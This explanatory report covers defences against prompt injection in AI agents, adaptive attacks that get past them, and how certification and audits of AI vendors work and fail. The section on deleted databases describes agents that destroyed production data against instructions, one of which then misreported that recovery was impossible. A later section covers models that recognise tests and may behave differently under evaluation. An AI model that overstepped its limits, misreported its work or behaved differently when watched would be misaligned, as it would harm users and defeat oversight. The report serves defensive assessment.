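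Progent is a built-in constraint whose rules depend partly on a model's judgement. The monitor enforces the rules exactly, but a model may draft a bad one. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent, and most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Progent also cannot stop an attack that stays within what the task allows, such as persuading a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options.

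CaMeL's policies can also depend on where an account number came from. Narisetty and colleagues report that no attack of the kind CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded on AgentDojo.

### Attackers who adapt

These rates mostly describe attacks written before the defence existed, but a real attacker can study the defence first. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against attackers who could do this. The defences work mainly on the model or the text it reads, by giving the model extra instructions, training it on examples of attacks or screening its input with a detector. For most, the original evaluations reported attack success near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Two of the defences let through as few as 1 per cent of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but over 95 per cent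 of the adapted ones.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets and also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants, so a petty fraudster would probably do worse. Some of the twelve defences were meant to stop users from extracting harmful material, which is a different problem from prompt injection. The tests also used different benchmarks, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. The results show that a low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a defence relying on a model's learned behaviour works.

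Narisetty and colleagues then tested Progent against an attack written to get around it. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both as the agent and to draft Progent's rules. Over three runs, the standard attack succeeded in an average of 25.8 per cent of cases without Progent and 4.2 per cent with it. The adapted attack succeeded in an average of 2.6 per cent.

That 2.6 per cent is not directly comparable with the 90 per cent, because Narisetty and colleagues tried one hand-written pattern of attack, while Nasr and colleagues searched through many and kept improving them. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that their changes also made the attack less persuasive to the agent, which would explain why it did worse than the standard one. They used only eight user tasks from each of three parts of AgentDojo, and in one of those parts no attack succeeded even without a defence.

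Built-in constraints can nevertheless be expected to hold up better than detectors. New wording may get an attacker past a detector, but it does not change which calls a monitor permits, so the attacker has to find a harmful call among the permitted ones or a fault in the monitor. Permitted calls can still leave considerable room for attack, since 27 per cent of the attacks in Alhindi's script needed only the task's own permissions.

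### Do newer models still need constraints?

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini date from 2024, and newer models resist the benchmark's standard attacks much better. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against two 2026 models tested on 20 banking cases each, even without a defence. By the rule of thumb used earlier, 20 cases rule out only success rates above about 15 per cent. The models still issued seven calls that the attacker wanted, and a monitor outside the agent blocked them.

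Recent models are more vulnerable to attacks designed to get past a particular defence than to fixed attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes software that generates such attacks for each defence. Fixed attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-v4-Pro less than 10 per cent of the time when it had no defence, and never when a detector called PIGuard was added. The generated attacks succeeded 8.2 per cent of the time despite PIGuard, more often than the fixed attacks had with no detector.

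GPT-5.5 did much worse in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026), which used a different set of attacks on 27 of AgentDojo's attack goals. Without enforcement, the attacks succeeded in 50.7 per cent of runs. With enforcement, the rate was 2.5 per cent for GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku combined, but for Grok-4 it fell only from 76.8 to 47.3 per cent. The paper treats the Grok-4 result as an anomaly, since the same enforcement had held that model's rate to 0.9 per cent on the paper's own tasks. A buyer should probably take it as a warning that enforcement that works in one setting may not work in another.

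Attackers also succeed more often when they make repeated attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, in which adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, at least one in a hundred would have succeeded about 99 per cent of the time (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰), so some cases evidently resist repeated attack. Even so, the single-attempt rate offers little reassurance to a firm whose inbox is open to anyone, because an attacker can keep trying.

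How the user words a request also affects how often attacks succeed. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tests with an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, generated attacks succeeded in 66.7 per cent of cases when the user left the choice of action most open, and in 13.9 per cent when the user specified the task fully. Requests like "Deal with this month's invoices" are closer to the open kind, and being able to delegate them is what makes an agent worth buying.

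### The cost in finished work

Constraints also stop some legitimate work. The table gives the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents completed with and without each safeguard. It includes PIGuard, a detector rather than a built-in constraint, for comparison.

| Safeguard | Agent's model | Tasks done without it | Tasks done with it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, only the functions needed | GPT-4o mini | 68% | 58% | Alhindi |
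| CaMeL | o3 | 84% | 77% | Narisetty and colleagues |
| Progent, during attacks | Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 27.1% | Narisetty and colleagues |
| Strict list of payees | two 2026 models | 100% | 80% | *aiAuthZ* |
| PIGuard | DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 89.5% | 54.4% | *AutoDojo* |

The seL4 test had only 37 ordinary tasks, each run three times, and a gap as large as ten points would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The true drop in the completion rate could be anywhere from zero to more than ten points. The model could see descriptions of every function, so one way it could fail a task was by trying a function it didn't need and being refused.

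Progent's effect on an agent's performance seems to depend heavily on which model drafts the rules. *Progent* reports little or no loss of usefulness when GPT-4o drafted them. When the small Qwen model did, the agent finished far fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls. CaMeL used nearly three times as much text, and the amount of text roughly determines what a customer pays for a model.

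The loss from the strict payee list occurred because the monitor blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new. The invoice firm would run into this regularly. Suppose, using invented figures, that 2 per cent of its 10,000 invoices a year each come from a different supplier that isn't yet on the list. A clerk would have 200 accounts to check, or about four a week. That seems little work for an agent that handles $20 million, provided the clerk checks each account with the supplier and doesn't copy it from the invoice.

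### Deleted databases

Benchmarks don't show what happens when a company deploys an agent with only an instruction to restrain it. In July 2025, the AI agent on Replit, a service that builds software for customers, deleted the production database (the live data) of an app that a user named Lemkin was building. It did so during a code freeze, when it was under instructions to change nothing.

The instruction was the only barrier because Replit then used one database for previews, testing and live data, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. The agent also falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He recovered it, and the app was only a demonstration, but he lost about 100 hours of work. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". He announced separate databases for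 development and production, better ways to restore data, and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

Replit's documentation now states that the agent cannot modify the production database. It can usually look at the live data, but only through a read-only copy. The agent can still change the production database indirectly if it deletes a column from the development database, because publishing the app carries that change over. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy and waits for approval, so the protection depends on how carefully the user reads the warning.

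A start-up called PocketOS had a similar loss on 24 April 2026. Its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it deleted the production database and its backups with a single request to Railway, the hosting company. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds. When he asked the agent to explain, it listed the safety rules it had broken. The list is poor evidence of why the agent acted as it did, since a model can produce a plausible explanation after the fact, but it does show that the agent had safety rules and deleted the data anyway.

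Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, reported that the agent had found a long-lived access token on disk. The token was meant for managing web addresses but allowed any operation, including deletion, which violates the principle of least privilege. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reported that Railway kept the backups on the same storage volume as the live data and did not ask for confirmation before deleting the volume. Railway's website already let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, but the programming interface the agent used did not.

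Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour period to deletions through that interface. An agent with a similar token could still order a deletion, but its owner would have two days to notice and reverse it. The invoice firm could similarly hold the first payment to any new or changed account for 48 hours, giving a clerk time to telephone the supplier.

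## How an audit becomes a certificate

An outside examiner who asked the hosting company for a list of its tokens and what each one allowed might have found the over-broad token that let an agent delete PocketOS's data. Customers rarely get to see such a list. Certification lets one examiner look on behalf of many customers and publish a conclusion, but the company being examined pays for most of the process.

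### From standard to withdrawal

Suppose the vendor of the invoice agent wants a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation runs its work. The certificate depends on seven steps:

1. A committee of experts from national standards bodies writes the standard. Their employers, which include AI companies, mostly pay for their time.
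2. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, checks that a certification company is competent and impartial. The certification company pays for this.
3. The vendor and the certification company agree on the scope, meaning the systems, versions, sites and period that the certificate will cover. From here on, the vendor pays.
4. Auditors read the vendor's documents, then interview staff and look at a sample of records to see whether people do what the documents require.
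5. The auditors report where the vendor falls short, and the vendor has to correct anything serious. Someone at the certification company who took no part in the audit then decides whether to issue the certificate.
6. Auditors come back at least once a year for a shorter check, called surveillance.
7. After three years the vendor pays for a fuller audit to renew the certificate. If the vendor no longer meets the standard, the certification company can suspend or withdraw the certificate, at the risk of losing a paying customer.

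The invoice firm pays nothing directly for the audit, but it also has no say in who conducts it. A vendor that finds one certification company too strict can try another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for standard terms of engagement to prevent such shopping around, compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Accreditation already gives certification companies some reason to be strict, because a company that loses it also loses much of its business.

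Buyers can easily overlook a certificate's scope. If the vendor's certificate covers only customer-service chatbots built at its Dublin office, the vendor can still mention it on the page that advertises the invoice agent. The certificate would be accurate, but the firm would learn nothing about the agent from it.

Even within the scope, auditors can miss problems because they check only a sample. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the vendor made 400 changes to the agent's software in a year, and the auditors pick 25 at random to check that a manager approved each one. If 40 of the 400 were never approved, the auditors would still find no unapproved changes in their sample about one time in fifteen.

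### Management systems, controls, products and developers

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how the vendor manages its AI. The auditors would check whether the vendor has assessed the risk of wrong payments and whether it investigates complaints. They would not normally measure how often the agent pays the wrong account, and a well-run vendor can still sell an agent that makes mistakes.

SOC 2 is an American scheme under which an accountant examines an organisation's controls, such as who can change its software and how it handles incidents. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. The result is an accountant's opinion rather than a certificate, although vendors often call themselves "SOC 2 certified". A Type 2 report describes each test and any exceptions, so customers who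 can read it, usually after signing a confidentiality agreement, can learn more than they would from a one-page certificate. Every SOC 2 report covers security, but the vendor chooses which of four other categories to include. One of these, processing integrity, concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately, and is probably the category that matters most to a firm that uses the system to pay its invoices.

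The EU's AI Act deals with products, and it requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to carry out a conformity assessment before selling it. The assessment must show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and credit scoring, the provider does the assessment itself, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, so the mark alone doesn't prove that an outsider examined the system. Some biometric systems, and AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices, must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. The provider pays the notified body. Paying invoices isn't on the Act's list, so the vendor in the example probably wouldn't need either kind of assessment.

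Brundage and colleagues propose auditing whole companies that develop frontier models, meaning models no more than about a year behind the most capable ones. They argue that auditing one model in isolation can miss risks from a company's internal use of AI, security or decision-making. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much auditors can see and therefore in how confident they can be.

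| Level | Access | Confidence | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months of querying several versions of a model; some internal information; written statements from the company | Limited: no glaring problems, if the company's statements are true | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months of partial access to the system's internals; samples of logs; records of decisions and incidents; interviews across the company | Moderate: can reveal negligence and selectively reported results, but not long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
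| AAL-3 | Years of full access to all models, with authority to examine any system or decision | High: can reveal most concealment, but not collusion or tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous access for several independent teams; unannounced inspections; checks on the hardware | Very high: should hold even if a well-funded company is trying to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

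At AAL-1, auditors might conclude that in three weeks they found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they might report that they repeated some of the company's tests and got the same results. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company must pay the auditors.

When the proposal appeared in January 2026, companies had already tried AAL-1 in early pilots. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of that year, but considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. They call their cost estimates highly uncertain. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain from demand for audits, though this doesn't make the distinctions between the levels less useful.

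Even the cheapest of these audits would cost at least three times what the invoice firm pays its vendor in a year. The vendor probably rents its model from a frontier developer, so it could cite that developer's audit. But that audit would not cover the software the vendor built around the model, including the part that connects to the bank.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

To learn how often the agent pays wrongly, someone has to run invoices through it. The rule of thumb from the first section, three divided by the number of error-free tests, comes from a short calculation. If the agent fails on a share p of invoices and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives

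p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Suppose an examiner runs the agent on 3,000 invoices that are representative of the firm's own and finds no wrong payments. Then p is about 0.1 per cent. An agent that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of making no errors, so the examiner can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p.

For a firm with 10,000 invoices a year, that still allows ten bad payments, or $20,000 at an average of $2,000 each. (All figures for the firm and its tests are invented.) If the examiner had found one failure, the limit would rise to about 16 bad payments. Lowering the limit to one bad payment a year would take 30,000 clean tests, as many as the invoices the firm receives in three years. A person who spent two minutes checking each result would need 1,000 hours.

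A representative sample also contains few of the invoices that could hurt the firm most. If one invoice in a thousand is for more than $100,000, the examiner will see about three of them. If all three pass, the examiner can rule out only failure rates above about 63 per cent for invoices of that size. The examiner can test more large invoices and report on them separately.

None of this applies to inputs that an attacker picks. If a certain phrase always makes the agent pay the wrong account, and it turns up by accident in one invoice in a million, the chance that 3,000 ordinary invoices include it is about 0.3 per cent, so the agent would almost certainly pass. A fraudster who discovers the phrase will put it in every invoice. Examiners can also hire people to attack the agent (red-teaming), and a successful attack is useful evidence. Examiners can't turn an unsuccessful attack into a failure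 rate in the same way, because no one knows how the hired attackers' attempts compare with the next fraudster's.

### How much a certificate should change a buyer's mind

Many buyers see only the certificate and have to decide how much to infer from it. Suppose that 70 per cent of vendors are sound, in the sense that their agents would serve the firm acceptably, and that 90 per cent of sound vendors and 60 per cent of unsound ones hold a certificate. (These figures are also invented.) Out of 100 vendors, 63 of the 70 sound ones and 18 of the 30 unsound ones are certified. A certified vendor is therefore sound with probability

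0.63 / (0.63 + 0.18) ≈ 0.78.

The certificate has raised the firm's confidence from 70 to 78 per cent. The lack of one should change it more, lowering it to about 37 per cent, because only 7 of the 19 uncertified vendors are sound. That would be unfair to a small vendor that is sound but can't afford the audit, so the firm would need different figures for vendors of that size.

The size of the change depends on the ratio between the two rates, here 0.9 to 0.6. A certificate would raise the firm's confidence from 70 to 95 per cent only if no more than about 11 per cent of unsound vendors held one. A second certificate with the same two rates would raise confidence from 78 to 84 per cent if an unsound vendor's chances of passing the second audit did not depend on having passed the first. In practice they often would depend on it, because ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 auditors may look at many of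 the same records.

In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) base their economic case for certifying AI on the economist George Akerlof's idea of a "market for lemons". If buyers can't tell good products from bad ones with the same marketing, they discount every seller's claims equally, and careful sellers earn nothing extra. They propose a certificate that depends on independently verified results in real use. This would help to the extent that unsound vendors found it harder to obtain, but with rates of 90 and 60 per cent, most of the problem would remain. The next section discusses studies of existing certificates, which give some idea of what the real rates might be.

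### Models that change after the audit

A crane that passes an inspection in March is much the same in June, but the invoice vendor may switch to a new model in April, and the 3,000 tests were of the old one. If the vendor changed models every month, the examiner would need 36,000 tests a year to keep the same confidence. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that results can drift as inputs and usage shift, which could happen if the firm took on many suppliers who write their invoices in another language.

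An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate remains valid when the vendor changes models because it doesn't depend on a particular version. For the same reason, it provides little evidence of how any version behaves, though its auditors can usefully check whether the vendor tests each new model before releasing it to customers. The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so a system that continues to learn after sale doesn't need a new assessment for those changes.

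Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse automatically when those conditions fail. At AAL-2, auditors would also record a statistical signature of the model they examined and compare it with the model in use. Attestation, a hardware-signed report of which software is running on that hardware, could give stronger evidence that the two match. They also recommend occasional deep assessments of slow-changing things such as a company's governance, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of the rest.

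Monitoring AI agents may be getting harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening. According to the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

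### Models that suspect a test

The calculation from 3,000 tests also assumes that the agent treats a test invoice as it would a real one. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). A model can consider this and decide that the situation is real, or that it is a test and behave no differently, so the figure doesn't show that the results were wrong.

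A figure from Anthropic's own audit comes closer to showing an effect. As cheema (2026) describes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. An outsider therefore knows that the audit's results may be off, but not in which direction or by how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published a few months earlier, had already listed as a limitation that test awareness might be more common than the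 company believed.

Ordinary invoices probably look less like a test than the situations safety researchers stage for a model, so the problem may be smaller for the firm. An examiner can reduce it further by mixing test invoices into the real ones and holding back the payments. Running more tests of the same kind won't help. If an agent pays 1 per cent of real invoices wrongly but takes extra care whenever it recognises a test, it could pass three million recognisable tests as easily as 3,000. The list of approved accounts doesn't have this weakness, because it works outside the model.

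### The law in December 2026

The EU has postponed its conformity assessments for high-risk AI. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

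California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on AI audits on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which will assess AI systems and models. According to a California State Senate press release, the framework is voluntary and starts on 1 January. AB 1405 regulates the auditors. The state must set up a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only those registered may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit". Both laws define a covered AI audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A private test of how accurately an agent pays invoices would probably fall outside that definition.

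Registration is weaker than accreditation. Under the law reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor registers by supplying information such as its contact details, any accreditations it holds, a description of its services and its operating procedure. The state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. It can investigate complaints and remove auditors who break the rules.

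The rules are fairly demanding. Auditors may not examine their own work, and their reports must list anything in scope that they did not assess and any important evidence they could not get. The report goes to the audited company, so a customer would have to ask that company for a copy. Reasonable payment from the audited company doesn't by itself count as a conflict of interest. An earlier version of the bill would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only forbids them from seeking or accepting one during the audit. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period for moves in both directions between auditors and the companies they audit.

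OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would add California rules while national and international standards were still developing.

Illinois became the first state to make independent audits of frontier developers compulsory, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its yearly audit requirement a year later. FMG Law's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill*, written before the governor signed the bill, explains that many of the main requirements fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The auditors will check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, so a developer that promises little will find the audit easier to pass.

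## Whether certified systems behave better

The previous section used invented rates to work out how much a certificate should change a buyer's mind. Nobody seems to have checked on any scale how certified AI systems actually behave. The best evidence comes from websites, computer security and factories, where researchers have independently checked the behaviour of organisations that passed a certification or audit.

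### Websites with a privacy seal

In the 2000s, TRUSTe certified the privacy practices of more than a thousand websites and gave them a seal to display. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared these sites with others using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software tested websites automatically. The software entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

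Among about 530,000 popular sites, SiteAdvisor's tests found that 5.4 per cent of those with TRUSTe certification were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of those without it. TRUSTe had certified 0.17 per cent of the trustworthy sites and 0.38 per cent of the untrustworthy ones. If the ratio between these two rates were the same for AI certificates, a buyer who was 70 per cent confident that a vendor was trustworthy should be only about 51 per cent confident after learning that the vendor was certified.

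The gap remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type. It also remained among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which matters because complicated sites have more ways to fail an automated test.

Edelman's explanation is that sites visitors would otherwise distrust gain the most from a seal, and that TRUSTe's was easy to get. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of themselves, and had revoked two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. By SiteAdvisor's later tests, none of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. Edelman had no record of how sites behaved in earlier years, so this trend reflects which sites joined and left and does not show whether members got worse.

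The main weakness is that SiteAdvisor measured things TRUSTe had never promised, such as how much email a site sent, which TRUSTe's rules did not limit. Edelman's answer is that users take a seal as a general sign of good conduct, whatever its rules cover. TRUSTe also objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and tended to err towards calling sites untrustworthy, and said that one of the four bad sites Edelman had named was on its customer list by mistake. The result rests on only 50 untrustworthy certified sites, and Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

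A stricter seal, BBBOnLine, may have done better. It required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory complaint record and meet about three dozen privacy rules. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample, or about 1 per cent, were untrustworthy. At the rate for uncertified sites, about seven would have been untrustworthy, and chance alone would produce three or fewer about 7 per cent of the time. Edelman writes that the advantage also holds among complex sites, but the table for those sites gives a negative figure, so this part of the evidence is shaky. The two programmes charged similar maximum fees, $7,000 and $7,999 a year, so price alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

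### Firms that claim less on their insurance

The figures are more encouraging for Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme that began in 2014. It covers five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, control over who has access, and defences against malicious software. For the ordinary certificate, a firm fills in a questionnaire and an assessor marks it. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an outside tester also examines the firm's computers.

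The UK government reports that organisations with the scheme's controls make 92 per cent fewer claims on their cyber insurance. Selection could explain the difference, since the firms that certify may already have been careful. Suppose, with invented figures, that certification has no effect, and that 1 per cent of careful firms and 15 per cent of careless ones make a claim each year. If only careful firms certify, and 80 per cent of uncertified firms are careless, the claim rate is 1 per cent for certified firms and 12.2 per cent for uncertified ones, which is also a 92 per cent difference.

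That example requires a fifteenfold difference between careful and careless firms and almost perfect sorting, so selection may well not be the whole explanation. But the claims data can't separate the two effects. Claims are also an imperfect count of attacks, because small firms can get basic insurance with the certificate and some may never think to claim on it.

Selection matters less to a buyer choosing a supplier than to a government deciding whether to require every firm to certify. The buyer can benefit from a certificate that only identifies careful firms, but the government needs to know whether certification makes careless firms safer.

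Stronger evidence comes from the wealth manager St. James's Place, which required about 2,800 small businesses in its network to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus and reported a fall of about 80 per cent in security incidents. Careless businesses couldn't opt out, which removes most of the selection problem. But the figure compares incidents before and after the requirement, with no control group of similar uncertified businesses, and the company probably tightened other security measures at the same time.

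### A flaw that skilled evaluators missed

A competent, thorough examiner can still pass a product with a serious fault. In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), Matúš Nemec and colleagues described one such fault, known as ROCA, in security chips made by the German company Infineon. The chips were certified under Common Criteria, an international scheme in which licensed laboratories evaluate security products, often over many months and with access to the designs.

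The chips generated keys for RSA, a method of encryption and digital signature. An RSA key depends on two large secret prime numbers, and anyone may know their product. The method is secure only if nobody can work back from the product to the primes. Finding large primes is slow on a small chip, so Infineon's software used a shortcut and produced only primes of the form

p = k·M + (65537ᵃ mod M),

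where M is the product of the first several dozen primes or more, and k and a are random whole numbers. No number of this form is divisible by a small prime, which saves the chip from testing many useless candidates. It also leaves far fewer possible primes than there should be. Nemec and colleagues estimated that an attacker with only the public half of a 2,048-bit key, a common size, could recover the secret half for at most about $40,000 of rented computing.

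Estonia had put the chips in about 750,000 identity cards, which people use to sign contracts and access public services. It had to suspend the cards' digital certificates in November 2017. The faulty software had been in use since at least 2012, so the flaw took five years or more to detect.

Infineon said the certification process had found no mathematical weakness in the method. Nemec and colleagues blamed secrecy for much of the delay in finding the flaw. Because the design was confidential, only the company and a few evaluators could study it, and the cryptographers most likely to recognise the problem never saw it. Outside researchers eventually found the flaw by generating large numbers of keys and noticing a pattern. A laboratory can complete all its tests of whether a chip resists tampering and makes working keys without checking whether the keys are too alike.

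This single case can't show how often certified chips fail or whether uncertified ones are worse. But it is relevant to AI audits, in which a few people typically examine confidential systems under agreements not to discuss them. If they all overlook the same thing, there may be nobody else who can notice it.

### When nobody may have looked

The 2026 allegations about Delve, an American start-up, concern whether auditors did the work at all. Delve sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports (the accountants' opinions described in the previous section) and similar documents, and says it has more than 1,700 customers. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026), an anonymous former client, alleged that the company wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any auditor had reviewed the evidence. DeepDelver also alleged that the software offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that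 had never taken place, and that over 99 per cent of clients in a six-month period went through one of two audit firms, which approved the reports without real checks.

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies this. It says that Delve issues no reports, that independent licensed auditors test the controls and reach their own opinions, and that customers can choose an auditor from outside its network. It also says that the minutes and other documents are templates for customers to correct, and that reports resemble each other because they follow the same standards. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported that the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign". Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory.

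Development Corporate, a consultancy, repeats a finding that 99.8 per cent of 494 SOC 2 reports shared identical text. This proves little, because much of a SOC 2 report is standard wording. The consultancy also mentions shared grammatical errors and nonsensical sentences, which are harder to explain if someone read each report closely, but they could still come from a template. The auditors' working papers would show what tests they had done, but customers don't normally see those papers.

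The price is stronger evidence, if DeepDelver's account is right. Delve first asked for $15,000 for SOC 2 alone, but ended at $6,000 for SOC 2, certification under ISO 27001 (an information security standard) and a 200-hour penetration test, in which hired experts simulate an attack. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the test, it would have paid only $30 an hour. DeepDelver says the test never took place, although a page that Delve hosted for the company's customers listed it as done.

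Those customers are the relying parties. A firm that received such a report from its invoice vendor would have had no easy way to tell it from a careful one. The accounting profession's oversight is slow. AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, says in its *Peer Review Summary* (2025) that other accountants review each enrolled audit firm once every three years. Lema AI's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* points out that a new firm can sell reports before its first review. AICPA now plans closer monitoring of reviews that involve SOC 2, and Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* says that a firm with substandard work may have to let an outside party review its completed audits.

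### A trial of honest auditing

The strongest evidence on what makes auditors honest comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there that are likely to pollute must hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. The regulator certified auditors, recertified them every two years, and could decertify them for false reports. No firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row.

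Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories over two years. A lottery placed 233 of them in the new system, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, then about $900. Factories in the old system paid an average of about 24,000, which was less than it cost to take the measurements properly at most of them.
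- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'.

Towards the end, engineers also rechecked a sample of factories in the old system. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 7 per cent of readings above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59 per cent above it. The auditors' false readings clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, the auditors overstated the share of readings within the limit by 29 percentage points. The new system cut this overstatement by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 points.

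These figures give rough estimates of the rates invented for the previous section. If auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty, a reading above the limit had about a 65 per cent chance of passing in the old system and a 14 per cent chance in the new one. A buyer who starts at 70 per cent confidence would move to about 78 per cent after a pass under the old system and about 94 per cent after a pass under the new one. The comparison gives a sense of how much auditors' incentives can change the value of a clean report, although it is based on factory readings rather than AI vendors.

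In the second year, 15 audit firms worked in both systems at once, and they reported more violations where the factory hadn't chosen them, so the difference wasn't simply due to the new system attracting better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories in the new system than among those in the old one. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) A few extremely dirty factories in the old system account for part of this difference. When Duflo and colleagues cap the highest 1 per cent of readings, the effect shrinks to 0.11, which is only just distinguishable from zero. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the improvement came mostly from the worst polluters, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the water or electricity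 of about a tenth of the factories, so the owners had reason to fear an honest report.

The trial's main weakness is that it tested the four changes only as a package. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but no control group received everything except the pay. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. Without rechecks, a factory could bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen, and even with rechecks, auditors would gain business from a reputation for leniency if factories could choose them.

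### Auditors chosen and paid by AI developers

An AI developer that hires its own auditor is like a factory under Gujarat's old system. The pressure on the auditor to be lenient could be greater than it was there, because there are only a few frontier developers and losing one as a client could cost an auditor much of its income. An auditor can be lenient without lying, by accepting a narrow scope, running the tests the developer suggests, or describing a serious problem mildly.

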